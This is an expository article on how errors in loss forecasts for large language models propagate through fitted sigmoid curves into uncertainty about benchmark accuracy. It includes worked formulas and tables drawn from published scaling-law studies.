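# How small errors in a loss forecast become large uncertainty about benchmark accuracy

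## Forecasting benchmark accuracy from loss

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Developers judge these models largely by their accuracy on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Accuracy is the share of those questions a model gets right. Training a large model is expensive, so developers want to forecast its accuracy beforehand. They usually do this using the loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. They train a series of small "ladder" models, extrapolate their loss to the size of the large target model, and convert the extrapolated loss into an accuracy with a fitted S-shaped curve.

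Much of the demand for such forecasts comes from planning. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, explain that developers try out the many choices of data and method in a training recipe at small scale, then extrapolate to pick the recipe that will do best in the final run. Developers also want forecasts for safety reasons. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), a sense of a model's capabilities before training can improve decisions about alignment, safety and deployment. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, add that accuracy forecasts would help safety teams anticipate the scale at which models acquire dangerous capabilities.

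### Loss and the power law

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that follows. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, and a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or 1 bit. The pretraining loss is the average loss over many tokens of text held out from training, and lower is better.

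Loss per token depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. The tokenizer for Meta's Llama 3 models averages 3.94 characters of English per token, while Llama 2's averages 3.17. Two models that used these tokenizers and gave a document the same probability would therefore have losses per token that differ by about a quarter. Bits per byte avoids this problem because it divides the total loss on a text, in bits, by the text's length in bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

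Researchers can compute the same quantity on a benchmark by giving the model a question followed by the correct answer and measuring the loss on the answer alone. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls this the task loss and reports it in bits per byte. Task loss ignores the wrong answer choices, while a variant called task cross-entropy compares the correct answer with them.

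Loss is attractive to forecasters because it falls smoothly as models grow. Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed this for language models over many orders of magnitude in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The formula most people now use comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and D is the number of tokens in training. A, B, α, β and E are constants that the forecaster fits to the ladder models. The first term is the loss due to the network's finite size, and the second is the loss due to finite training. Both shrink toward zero as N and D grow. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because the next word can't always be predicted. Researchers call E the irreducible loss and the sum of the other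 two terms the reducible loss.

Hoffmann and colleagues' own model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With their constants, the formula gives 0.085 for the size term, 0.142 for the data term and 1.693 for E, a loss of about 1.92 nats per token. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, fitted the formula again and got different constants, with E at 1.817. Those constants give a loss of about 1.97 for the same model. The two fits differ by just under 3 percent of the loss, but most of the loss is irreducible, and training can change only the rest. Three percent of the total is about a quarter of the reducible part on the first fit and well over a third on the second.

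### How a benchmark produces a score

Most of the benchmarks in this literature are multiple choice, and there are two common ways to present such questions to a language model. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed evaluation standard, illustrates both with a school science question about whether the Earth's core is mostly basalt, iron, magma or quartz.

In ranked classification, the evaluator places each answer after the question without listing the other options, computes the model's loss on that answer, and counts the answer with the lowest loss as the model's choice. Longer answers accumulate more loss, so evaluators usually divide the loss by the number of characters in the answer, or correct for how probable the answer would be without the question. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the options with letters, and the evaluator checks which letter the model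 assigns the highest probability.

The question format can change a model's measured accuracy a great deal. Gu and colleagues measured Llama 3 70B on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, at 93.7 percent in the lettered multiple-choice format and 69.0 percent in ranked classification. But the weakest eight of their 15 models scored close to random in the multiple-choice format and clearly above random in ranked classification. Gu and colleagues also tested one 7-billion-parameter model throughout its training on MMLU, a broad exam in 57 subjects. Its multiple-choice score stayed at the level of guessing until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens.

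Forecasters have to work from small models, so they mostly forecast ranked classification, where small models give a usable signal. However, a good forecast of that score may not accurately predict the score on lettered multiple-choice questions, which a developer would report for a strong finished model.

The lower end of the accuracy scale is the chance level, the accuracy a model would get by guessing at random. This is 25 percent on questions with four options, 50 percent with two, and practically zero when the model must write out its own answer, as in competition mathematics. Van Adrichem and colleagues point out that small models often score near zero on hard benchmarks of this kind, which leaves no trend to extrapolate. This is a large part of the reason for forecasting accuracy from loss, which improves visibly even while accuracy is flat.

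### The two-step forecast

The first step predicts the loss of the target model, usually from the power law. The second predicts accuracy from loss. Bhagia and colleagues write the curve for the second step as

Acc(L) = a/(1 + exp(−k(L − L0))) + b

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. When the loss is high, the model is guessing, so accuracy stays at the chance level even if the loss rises further. When the loss is low, the model gets nearly everything right, so accuracy levels off near 100 percent. Between these extremes, accuracy climbs as the loss falls.

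The parameters are easy to misread because a is negative in the fitted curves, since accuracy rises as loss falls. The constant b is the ceiling, which accuracy approaches at very low loss. The sum a + b is the floor, which it approaches at very high loss, and the size of a is the difference between the two. L0 is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between floor and ceiling. The larger the steepness k, the narrower the range of losses around L0 over which accuracy rises from floor to ceiling.

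Bhagia and colleagues fitted one such curve to each of eight benchmarks in ranked classification, with task loss as the input. The fitted ceiling was 99 or 100 percent for all eight, while the other fitted values varied more.

| Benchmark | Answers offered | Chance level | Fitted floor (a + b) | Midpoint L0 (bits per byte) | Steepness k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 26% | 0.62 | 4.83 |
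| HellaSwag | 4 | 25% | 26% | 0.77 | 12.74 |
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 25% | 22% | 0.71 | 5.91 |
| ARC-Easy | 4 | 25% | 35% | 0.74 | 4.13 |
| PIQA | 2 | 50% | 54% | 0.96 | 5.03 |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 20% | 14% | 1.13 | 2.21 |
| Social IQa | 3 | 33% | 40% | 0.89 | 7.16 |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 25% | 21% | 1.08 | 4.31 |

The floors are near the chance level, although the fit doesn't require this, and on ARC-Easy the gap is 10 points. The ceilings are less informative than they look, because Bhagia and colleagues added an artificial data point with zero loss and perfect accuracy to every fit to keep the curve from degenerating on noisy benchmarks.

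On MMLU, the power law fitted to the ladder predicts a task loss of roughly 0.75 bits per byte for a target model with 7 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens, and the sigmoid converts that loss to an accuracy of about one half. The same power law gives a loss of about 0.9 for the best of the ladder models, which have at most 1.3 billion parameters. The sigmoid's midpoint is at 0.62, a lower loss than that of any model in the fit or the target model. The forecaster therefore infers the upper half of the curve from the lower half and the assumption that the curve is a sigmoid.

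That assumption is one of two that *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) identifies in forecasts of this type. The other is that average loss captures everything about a model that matters for its accuracy. This second assumption has some support. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models with equal pretraining loss have equal capabilities, even when they differ in size or architecture, provided they trained on the same data. That condition matters because developers often change their data. The sigmoid assumption is less reliable, since accuracy follows no regular trend on many benchmarks. An earlier survey by Lourie and colleagues found that as few as 39 percent of tasks scale reliably.

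A direct forecast instead predicts accuracy from model size and data, or from computing power, without predicting loss first. OpenAI did something close to this when it extrapolated GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. A two-step forecast has more data to fit, because every checkpoint, a copy of a model saved partway through training, provides another pair of loss and accuracy values. Bhagia and colleagues had about 1,400 such pairs for the second step from 16 training runs.

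### From GPT-3 to Llama 3

Lukas Finnveden made an early forecast of this kind in the 2020 blog post *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. He took the published results of eight models from the GPT-3 family, rescaled their accuracies so that guessing scored zero, and plotted them against loss. He then extended the plots with straight lines and sigmoids, and used Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws to estimate how large a model would need to be to reach a given loss. The main weakness, as Finnveden noted, is that noisy data make it hard to tell where an S-curve will bend unless many of the points lie past the bend. Gadre and colleagues later fitted a related curve, an exponential, to the average error over 17 benchmarks, and cautioned that individual benchmarks can be difficult to predict.

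In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used the two-step method to forecast the accuracy of a 405-billion-parameter model on one benchmark, ARC-Challenge. It first trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters, using between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 floating-point operations (FLOPs), the arithmetic steps used to measure compute. It fitted a linear relation between these models' training compute and their loss on the benchmark's correct answers. It then fitted a sigmoid from that loss to accuracy, adding data from the older Llama 2 models. Training the 405-billion-parameter model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, almost 4,000 times as many as the largest run used in the first step. Meta reports that the forecast "only slightly underestimates" the final accuracy.

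The extrapolation covers an impressive distance, but only on one benchmark, and Meta describes the error without giving a number. Meta also had the Llama 2 models, an advantage many forecasters lack. These models were stronger than the small ones, so they supplied points further up the curve, where Finnveden's problem matters. Meta had trained them on different data with a different tokenizer, so the forecast relied on the relation between loss and accuracy carrying over from one model family to the next, as it apparently did on ARC-Challenge.

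Bhagia and colleagues took the sigmoid from Meta, replaced compute with model size and data as separate variables, and extended the method to their eight benchmarks. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) calls the two-step fit the traditional approach and notes that the sigmoid step is sensitive to the fitting procedure's starting values.

### Two ways to state an error

Studies of these forecasts report errors in absolute or relative terms. If the forecast is 60 percent and the finished model scores 50 percent, the absolute error is 10 percentage points. The relative error is the absolute error divided by the true value, which here is 20 percent. The same absolute error is a larger relative error when accuracy is low. A miss of 5 points is a relative error of 20 percent when the true accuracy is 25 percent, but under 6 percent when it is 90 percent. Relative error also depends on whether a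 study forecasts the accuracy or the error rate. If a model gets 90 percent right and the forecast was 92 percent, the relative error is about 2 percent for the accuracy but 20 percent for the error rate.

Relative error suits loss because it is the same whether loss is measured in nats or bits. Accuracy errors are easier to interpret in percentage points, because accuracy has a fixed range and readers can see how much of it an error covers. Bhagia and colleagues report accuracy errors in both forms, and van Adrichem and colleagues use percentage points.

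A two-step forecast predicts a model's loss and then uses it to predict accuracy, so an error in the loss forecast becomes an error in the accuracy forecast. Suppose a developer's loss forecast for a new model is off by 3 percent, about as much as the two fits disagree on Chinchilla. What does the developer still know about the model's accuracy?

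## What a sigmoid does to an error in the loss

An error in the loss forecast changes the accuracy forecast more when the sigmoid is steeper. On the eight curves that Bhagia and colleagues fitted, a 3 percent error in the loss moves the accuracy forecast by at most roughly 1.5 to 5.5 points, depending on the curve, so the forecast is still informative. On a curve five times as steep as the steepest of those, a 3 percent uncertainty in the loss leaves almost any score possible.

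### The slope formula

Let s be the share of the climb from floor to ceiling that a model has completed. It is 0 at the floor, one half at the midpoint and 1 at the ceiling. The sigmoid from the previous section then becomes

s = 1/(1 + exp(k(L − L0))), with accuracy = floor + |a|·s

where |a| is the height of the curve, in percentage points of accuracy. Differentiating with respect to L gives a slope of −|a|·k·s(1 − s). A small error ΔL in the loss therefore moves the accuracy forecast by about

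|ΔAcc| ≈ |a|·k·s(1 − s)·|ΔL|

The factor s(1 − s) depends on the model's position on the curve. It equals 0.25 at the midpoint, 0.09 a tenth of the way up, and about 0.01 a hundredth of the way up. The largest possible shift is therefore |a|·k·|ΔL|/4, at the midpoint. Because this factor varies, k alone doesn't determine the sensitivity. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes the same observation about a related curve of benchmark scores against compute spent on reinforcement learning. That curve's slope also contains a factor of the form q(1 − q), so the fitted exponent doesn't determine the local rate of improvement.

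Forecasters usually state a loss error as a fraction of the loss. If that fraction is ε, then ΔL is ε·L0 at the midpoint, and the shift in accuracy is

|ΔAcc| ≈ |a|·k·L0·ε/4

The product k·L0 has no units, so it is a fair way to compare benchmarks whose losses differ in size. Switching from bits to nats, for example, multiplies L0 by 0.69 and divides k by the same number, which leaves the product unchanged. Accuracy climbs from one tenth to nine tenths of the sigmoid's height as the loss falls by a fraction 4.4/(k·L0) of the midpoint loss L0. That fraction is 44 percent if the product is 10 and 9 percent if it is 50.

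### Eight fitted curves

Applying this to Bhagia and colleagues' published parameters gives each benchmark's sensitivity at its midpoint. The heights below are calculated with a ceiling of 100 percent. Some fitted ceilings were 99 percent, but the difference is too small to matter here.

| Benchmark | Height (points) | k·L0 | Shift per 1% of loss (points) | Shift for a 3% error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
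| HellaSwag | 74 | 9.8 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| Social IQa | 60 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 79 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 78 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| MMLU | 74 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| PIQA | 46 | 4.8 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 86 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 65 | 3.1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

These shifts are modest. On seven of the eight benchmarks, a 3 percent error in the loss forecast changes the predicted accuracy by less than 3 points. The MMLU forecast described earlier is typical. It puts the target model about a third of the way up the curve, where a loss 3 percent higher or lower would change the accuracy by a little under 2 points.

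HellaSwag is the most sensitive because its curve rises over a narrower range of losses. A model goes from a tenth to nine tenths of the curve's height as its loss falls from 0.94 to 0.60 bits per byte. On MMLU, the loss has to fall from 1.07 to 0.17 for the same rise.

If 3 percent is the standard deviation of the loss errors, and the errors follow a normal distribution, about one forecast in three will miss by more than 3 percent and one in twenty by about 6 percent or more. For a HellaSwag forecast at the midpoint, the 95 percent range should then run from 53 to 73 percent accuracy. For MMLU, it should be between 6 and 7 points wide. A developer could fairly call the HellaSwag forecast informative and still not know whether the model will get about half or nearly three quarters of the questions right.

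The two-step method is often said to compound errors. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) attributes the method's poor extrapolation in its own tests to a "compounding of errors", in which the step from loss to accuracy amplifies mistakes from the step from compute to loss. Whether the sigmoid amplifies an error depends on the benchmark. At the HellaSwag midpoint, where accuracy is 63 percent, a 1 percent error in the loss becomes a relative error of almost 3 percent in the accuracy. On MMLU, PIQA, CommonsenseQA and ARC-Easy, it becomes a relative error of less than 1 percent. The sigmoid shrinks errors on half of these benchmarks, at least by this measure, so amplification can't fully explain every bad two-step forecast.

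By the same formula, a developer who wants a 95 percent range of plus or minus 5 points of accuracy at the sigmoid's midpoint needs a loss forecast with a standard deviation of about 4.6 percent or less on MMLU and 1.4 percent or less on HellaSwag.

### A much steeper curve

None of the eight curves is steep enough to make a reasonable loss forecast useless, so this example of a curve that steep is hypothetical. Suppose a benchmark with four answer options has a floor of 25 percent, a ceiling of 100 percent and a k·L0 of 50. Suppose also that the forecast loss is exactly at the midpoint, so the forecast accuracy is 62.5 percent, and that the loss errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 percent.

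The slope formula fails here because it treats the curve as a straight line, and errors this large extend well beyond its nearly straight part. The formula gives a standard deviation of 28 points and a 95 percent interval from 7 to 118 percent, which includes impossible scores above 100 percent.

Working with the logit of s avoids the problem. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(s/(1 − s)). On a sigmoid it equals k(L0 − L), which is linear in the loss, so a given loss error moves the logit by the same amount anywhere on the curve. In the example, one standard deviation is 50 × 0.03 = 1.5 logits, and the 95 percent interval extends 1.96 × 1.5 = 2.94 logits on either side of zero. The ends of the interval correspond to 5 and 95 percent of the curve's height, or accuracies of 29 and 96 percent. From so wide a range, the developer can conclude little more than that the model will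 probably do better than guessing.

The shape of the uncertainty changes as well. When the logit of a quantity follows a normal distribution, the quantity itself has what statisticians call a logit-normal distribution. Writing x for the logit and σ for its standard deviation, the probability density of s for a forecast centered on the midpoint is proportional to

exp(−x²/(2σ²)) / (s(1 − s))

The numerator is the bell curve, which favors outcomes near the midpoint. The denominator favors outcomes near the floor and ceiling, because the flat ends of the sigmoid squeeze a wide range of losses into a few points of accuracy. With a small σ, the bell curve wins and the distribution has a single peak in the middle. To find where this stops being true, set the derivative of the density to zero, which gives

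x = σ²·tanh(x/2)

The midpoint, x = 0, always solves this equation. For small x the right-hand side is approximately σ²x/2, so two more solutions appear when σ is greater than √2, about 1.41 logits. The distribution then has two peaks, with a dip between them at the midpoint.

At 1.5 logits, the example is just past the threshold, so the density at the two peaks, at accuracies of about 42 and 83 percent, is only 2 percent higher than at the midpoint. The distribution is close to flat over most of the range. The chance that the accuracy falls between 55 and 70 percent, the middle fifth of the curve's height, is 21 percent, compared with 20 percent if every height were equally likely. The forecast of 62.5 percent is still the correct average, but the developer has no reason to expect a score near it.

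If the standard deviation of the loss were 6 percent, the spread would be 3 logits and the two peaks would be almost at the floor and the ceiling. The accuracy would have a 46 percent chance of falling in the lowest or highest tenth of the range, below 32.5 or above 92.5 percent, and only an 11 percent chance of falling in the middle fifth. The average would still be 62.5 percent, although a score near that would be unlikely. A developer in this position would do better to report two scenarios, one in which the model has learned the task and one in which it hasn't.

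This two-peaked case occurs only when k·L0·ε exceeds 1.41. The standard deviation of the loss forecast would have to be above 14 percent on HellaSwag and above 47 percent on MMLU. A forecaster working with task losses like those of Bhagia and colleagues is therefore unlikely to encounter this case on these benchmarks.

A large k·L0 could arise more easily with pretraining loss, because most of that loss is irreducible and all the change in benchmark accuracy has to happen within the narrow band above it. If accuracy went from a tenth to nine tenths of the sigmoid's height as the pretraining loss fell from 2.2 to 2.0 nats, k would be 22 and k·L0 would be 46. The irreducible part doesn't affect how well the model answers questions, but it increases L0 and therefore the size of a 3 percent error in nats.

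### Near the floor and the ceiling

The sigmoid is flatter away from its midpoint, so an error in the loss changes the predicted accuracy less there. At one tenth or nine tenths of the sigmoid's height, the slope is 36 percent of its maximum, and at one fiftieth it is 8 percent. A forecaster can be badly wrong about the loss of a very weak or very strong model and still predict the model's accuracy nearly correctly.

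The sigmoid damps errors away from the midpoint more than errors toward it, because the curve flattens with distance from the midpoint. For a model that has completed a tenth of the climb, an error of one logit toward the midpoint raises s from 10 to 23 percent, while an equal error in the other direction lowers it only to 4 percent.

On a steep curve, this lopsidedness can make a forecast near the floor look safer than it is. Suppose that, on the same hypothetical benchmark, the forecast loss is higher than L0 by 6 percent of L0. The logit is then −3 and the accuracy forecast is 28.6 percent, barely better than guessing. With a standard deviation of 1.5 logits as before, the 95 percent interval runs from 25 to 61 percent. The average outcome is about 32 percent, so the expected gain over chance is twice the gain in the central forecast. The model also has about a one in ten chance of exceeding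 44 percent, a quarter of the way up the curve. If the benchmark measured a dangerous capability, a safety team would care more about that chance than about the central forecast.

Farther above the midpoint, an error in the forecast loss has little effect on accuracy. When the forecast loss is above the midpoint by 15 percent of L0, the upper end of the 95 percent interval is only 1 percent of the curve's height, which is less than a point of accuracy.

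The same flatness becomes a problem when researchers use the curve in reverse. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) converts a model's benchmark score into a loss with the inverse of the sigmoid, then calculates how many parameters a reference model would need to reach that loss. The inverse is steep where the sigmoid is flat. On the HellaSwag curve, an extra point of accuracy changes the inferred loss by about 0.004 bits per byte at the midpoint, but by 0.022 at 95 percent of the curve's height. Small errors in the scores of strong models would therefore produce much larger errors in the inferred losses.

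### Uncertainty in the curve itself

The forecaster has to estimate the curve as well as the loss, and errors in the curve's parameters have different effects. Only the difference between L and L0 enters the formula, so an error in the midpoint L0 changes the forecast as much as an equal error in the loss. An error in k has no effect at the midpoint, and elsewhere an error of 10 percent moves the forecast by at most about 2 percent of the curve's height. An error in the ceiling matters more the higher the model is on the curve. If the fitted ceiling is 10 points too high, the forecast is 5 points too high at the midpoint and 9 points too high nine tenths of the way from floor to ceiling.

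How well the ladder models determine these parameters depends on how far up the curve they reach. Close to the floor, s is small and the sigmoid is nearly an exponential:

accuracy ≈ floor + |a|·exp(k·L0)·exp(−k·L)

In this region, |a| and L0 appear only in the product |a|·exp(k·L0). A curve with half the height can match the same data if its midpoint is at a slightly higher loss. Data from the ladder models can determine k and this product, but can't separate the ceiling from the midpoint.

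Two curves can nearly agree at the ladder models' losses and still differ widely at the target model's loss. Suppose both have a floor of 25 percent and a k of 10, but the first has a ceiling of 100 percent and a midpoint of 0.80 bits per byte, while the second has a ceiling of 62.5 percent and a midpoint of 0.87. At a loss of 1.2, both give an accuracy of 26.3 percent, and at 1.1 they give 28.6 and 28.4 percent. For a target model with a loss of 0.7, the first gives 80 percent and the second 57 percent. No realistic benchmark could distinguish the curves using only ladder models with losses of 1.1 and above, and the 23-point disagreement would remain even if the loss forecast were perfect. Neither curve is especially steep, since k·L0 is below 9 for both.

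Forecasts based on weak models do go wrong in this way. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a sigmoid directly from model size to accuracy on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, using the two smallest Qwen2.5 models. With so little data to constrain it, the curve predicted close to 100 percent accuracy for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12 percent. They also tried a two-step forecast of accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, for the Delphi ladder, a series of models trained with between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 FLOPs. The smaller models scored around zero, so the fitted sigmoid stayed flat at zero, and the forecasts for the largest model were 16 to 24 points too low. The data were compatible with both a steeply rising curve and a flat one, and the fitting procedure had little basis for choosing between them.

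Forecasters often respond by adding stronger models from elsewhere, as Meta did for Llama 3. Xiao and colleagues did the same because most of their own ladder models (5 million to 0.8 billion parameters) performed at the level of random guessing. When van Adrichem and colleagues added 11 outside models to the Delphi data, the sigmoid fitted well, but the loss forecast remained a problem. They report that the accuracy forecast was "very sensitive" to small errors in bits per byte, because the largest model was close to the steepest part of the curve. Its accuracy was 25.9 percent, and on a curve running from 0 to 100 percent, the slope there is already 77 percent of its maximum. They also point out that a developer training a model beyond the scale of any public one won't have stronger outside models to add.

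Data from partway up the curve don't always determine its ceiling. In one training run in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, the fitted ceiling on a mathematics benchmark was 100 percent, the highest value the researchers allowed, so it mostly reflects that limit. The midpoint was near the end of the compute range used for fitting. A second run on the same benchmark gave a ceiling of 90 percent and a much earlier midpoint. The choice of a sigmoid was also uncertain, because a straight line in the logarithm of compute fit the same range about as well. Which of the two extrapolated better varied between runs and benchmarks.

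The usual practice of reporting one best fit hides this ambiguity. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) used the standard procedure to fit the power law that predicts loss to four published ladders, then searched for other parameter values that matched the data at least as well. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest training run, the alternatives gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of this spread was due to poor optimization, since the standard fits were 2 to 180 percent worse than the best possible fit. But on an artificial ladder, the estimates from two fits within 1 percent of the optimum still differed by a factor of 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei didn't study sigmoids, but a four-parameter sigmoid fitted to one end of its range probably has the same problem. The two curves above are a simple case of it.

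There is a standard way to carry uncertainty about fitted parameters into a forecast. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) uses it for models that process both images and text. The variance of the forecast is

σ² = Jᵀ·Cov(θ)·J

where J lists how much the forecast changes per unit change in each parameter, and Cov(θ) is a matrix of the parameters' estimated variances and of how their errors move together. The matrix matters for a sigmoid because the errors in the ceiling and the midpoint are linked. The weakness of the method is that it treats the curve as a straight line in its parameters, like the slope formula. It works when the data determine the parameters fairly well, and it can give meaningless intervals when they don't. It also takes the shape of the curve for granted.

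### Error from the test set

The finished model's measured score has an error of its own, because a benchmark contains a limited number of questions. If the model would answer a share p of all such questions correctly, and the benchmark has n questions drawn independently, the standard error of the score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

At an accuracy of 50 percent, the standard error is 2.2 points for the 500 questions in OpenBookQA's test set and 0.4 points for the 14,042 questions in MMLU. For the 60 AIME problems that van Adrichem and colleagues used, it would be 4.2 points at an accuracy of 12 percent. Halving the error takes four times as many questions. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) argues that evaluators should routinely report standard errors, and notes that they were still mostly missing from question-and-answer benchmarks, with Llama 3's technical report an exception.

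This formula probably overstates the problem for a forecaster, because the ladder models and the target model answer the same questions. If those questions are easier than average, all the scores rise together, and the fitted curve accounts for part of the difference. The remaining error comes from chance in which questions the target model gets right. On a small benchmark, this error can still be as large as the effect of a loss error, and a better loss forecast will not remove it.

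### When errors add and when they cancel

If the three errors are independent, their variances add, so the combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of their squared standard deviations. The table below shows this calculation for forecasts at the midpoint, assuming a standard deviation of 3 percent in the loss and an illustrative 2 percent in the fitted midpoint. The steep benchmark is the hypothetical one from earlier, with 500 questions. Its figures come from the full logit-normal distribution because the slope formula fails for this benchmark.

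| Benchmark | From the loss | From the curve's midpoint | From the test set | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.7 points | 1.1 points | 0.4 points | 2.0 points |
| OpenBookQA | 2.8 points | 1.8 points | 2.2 points | 4.0 points |
| Hypothetical steep benchmark | 20 points | 16 points | 2.2 points | 22 points |

The errors combine as squares, so the largest one accounts for most of the total. More test questions would barely improve the forecasts for MMLU and the steep benchmark, but would noticeably improve the forecast for OpenBookQA. On the steep benchmark, the combined error is smaller than the squares alone would give, because accuracy can't go below the floor or above the ceiling.

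The errors often aren't independent, though. An error that affects every measured loss in the same proportion cancels. If an unusual prompt made all losses 1 percent too high, for the ladder models and the forecast alike, the fitted midpoint would also be 1 percent too high and the accuracy forecast wouldn't change. The error doesn't cancel when the forecast and the curve rely on losses measured in different ways. Van Adrichem and colleagues remeasured the Delphi models' losses with a somewhat different prompt and set of problems, and their values differed from the published ones by 0.84 percent on average and 2.09 percent at most. A forecaster who combined one set of losses with a curve fitted to the other could introduce an error of that size even without extrapolating. At the midpoint, a mismatch of 0.84 percent would shift the accuracy forecast by about 1.5 points on HellaSwag and 8 points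 on the steep benchmark.

Averaging over several benchmarks helps only if their errors differ. Suppose a developer forecasts the mean accuracy on Bhagia and colleagues' eight benchmarks, with every forecast at the midpoint of its sigmoid. If the eight loss errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of 3 percent, the standard deviation of the mean is 1.0 point. If the power law is too optimistic by 3 percent on all eight, because the training run went worse than the ladder suggested, the mean is off by 2.5 points. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind wouldn't reduce that error.

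Errors in the curve have less effect on comparisons between training recipes. A sigmoid always rises as the loss falls, so if the same curve holds for both recipes, the recipe with the lower forecast loss also has the higher forecast accuracy, whatever the values of k, L0 and the ceiling. A developer who only wants to pick the better recipe needs to know only which loss will be lower. The curve becomes important when the developer wants to know how many points of accuracy the better recipe will add, or whether the finished model will pass a particular score.

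## How far off loss forecasts are

The 3 percent error used so far is realistic for forecasts across published model families. It is too high for a developer who trains a consistent ladder of models and measures loss on ordinary web text. Such forecasts have missed the pretraining loss by less than 1 percent at 300 times the ladder's compute. On other kinds of text, or with too few ladder models, errors have ranged from about 7 to 37 percent.

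The error also depends on whether the forecaster extrapolates from small models to a large one or from the early part of a training run to its end. Even runs that differ only in their random seed end at slightly different losses, which limits how accurate any forecast can be.

### From small models to a large one

Gadre and colleagues tested loss forecasts under controlled conditions. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three text collections (C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb), using between 5 and 640 training tokens per parameter. Their formula is Hoffmann and colleagues' power law with equal exponents for model size and data, rewritten in terms of the compute C and the number of tokens per parameter M:

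L(C, M) = E + (a·M^η + b·M^(−η))·C^(−η)

"Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks" fits the four constants E, a, b and η to five small runs, the largest with 411 million parameters. It then forecasts the loss on C4 text of two larger models trained on RedPajama, one with 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens, the other with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens. Training each one took about 300 times as much compute as the five small runs combined, and both forecasts were off by 0.7 percent.

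This test wasn't fully blind, because the researchers had chosen the ladder's configurations after a search over 435 small models and had already seen them extrapolate well to 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters on another data mix. Marin, an open model-development project, ran a stricter test with the Delphi ladder by registering its forecast in advance. According to Marin's model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the forecast was within 0.2 percent of the final loss of a model with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion training tokens. The forecast used a 300th of that model's training compute.

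The text used to measure the loss can matter more than how far the forecast extrapolates. When Gadre and colleagues measured the same 1.4-billion-parameter model on RedPajama text, the kind it had trained on, the forecast was off by 15.4 percent. The model did better than predicted, and they suspect that its long training run included near-copies of the test passages. For models trained on English C4 text, the error on German text reached 7.6 percent, and errors on programming languages were often high. Benchmark questions also differ from web text, so a good forecast of pretraining loss doesn't guarantee a good forecast of task loss. The next section examines task loss forecasts for finished models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

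Forecasts across model families from many developers have been less accurate. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to losses from 485 published models. For each family, they set aside the largest model, fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to the smaller ones, and compared the forecast with the losses from later in the largest model's training. At best, these forecasts were typically off by 4 percent. Assuming that the largest model would do no better than the smaller ones gave an average error of 18 percent.

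Choshen and colleagues regard a 4 percent error in a loss forecast as about as small as a developer needs. They found no widely adopted change in training methods that had been justified by a smaller difference in loss, and they argue that a forecast with a 20 percent error can still be useful for choosing between some methods. The 4 percent standard is too loose for forecasting benchmark accuracy, because an error of that size in the task loss would shift a HellaSwag forecast at the sigmoid's midpoint by about 7 percentage points.

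They also tried forecasting from a single smaller model, taking the constants for model size from earlier work. For Meta's OPT model with 175 billion parameters, the error was 15 percent from the 30-billion-parameter model, 25 percent from 13 billion and 37 percent from 8.7 billion. The difference in size clearly mattered here, but it doesn't explain everything, since the same approach predicted the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model from the 1-billion-parameter one with an error below 1 percent. With several ladder models, forecasts for Pythia, another family of open models, remained reliable at 34 times the size of the largest model in the fit.

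Some of the errors come from poor data, which a forecaster can remove before fitting. For OPT and Pythia, Choshen and colleagues had errors above 15 percent when they used all checkpoints, and 4 to 10 percent when they dropped those from the first 10 billion tokens of training, when the loss is erratic.

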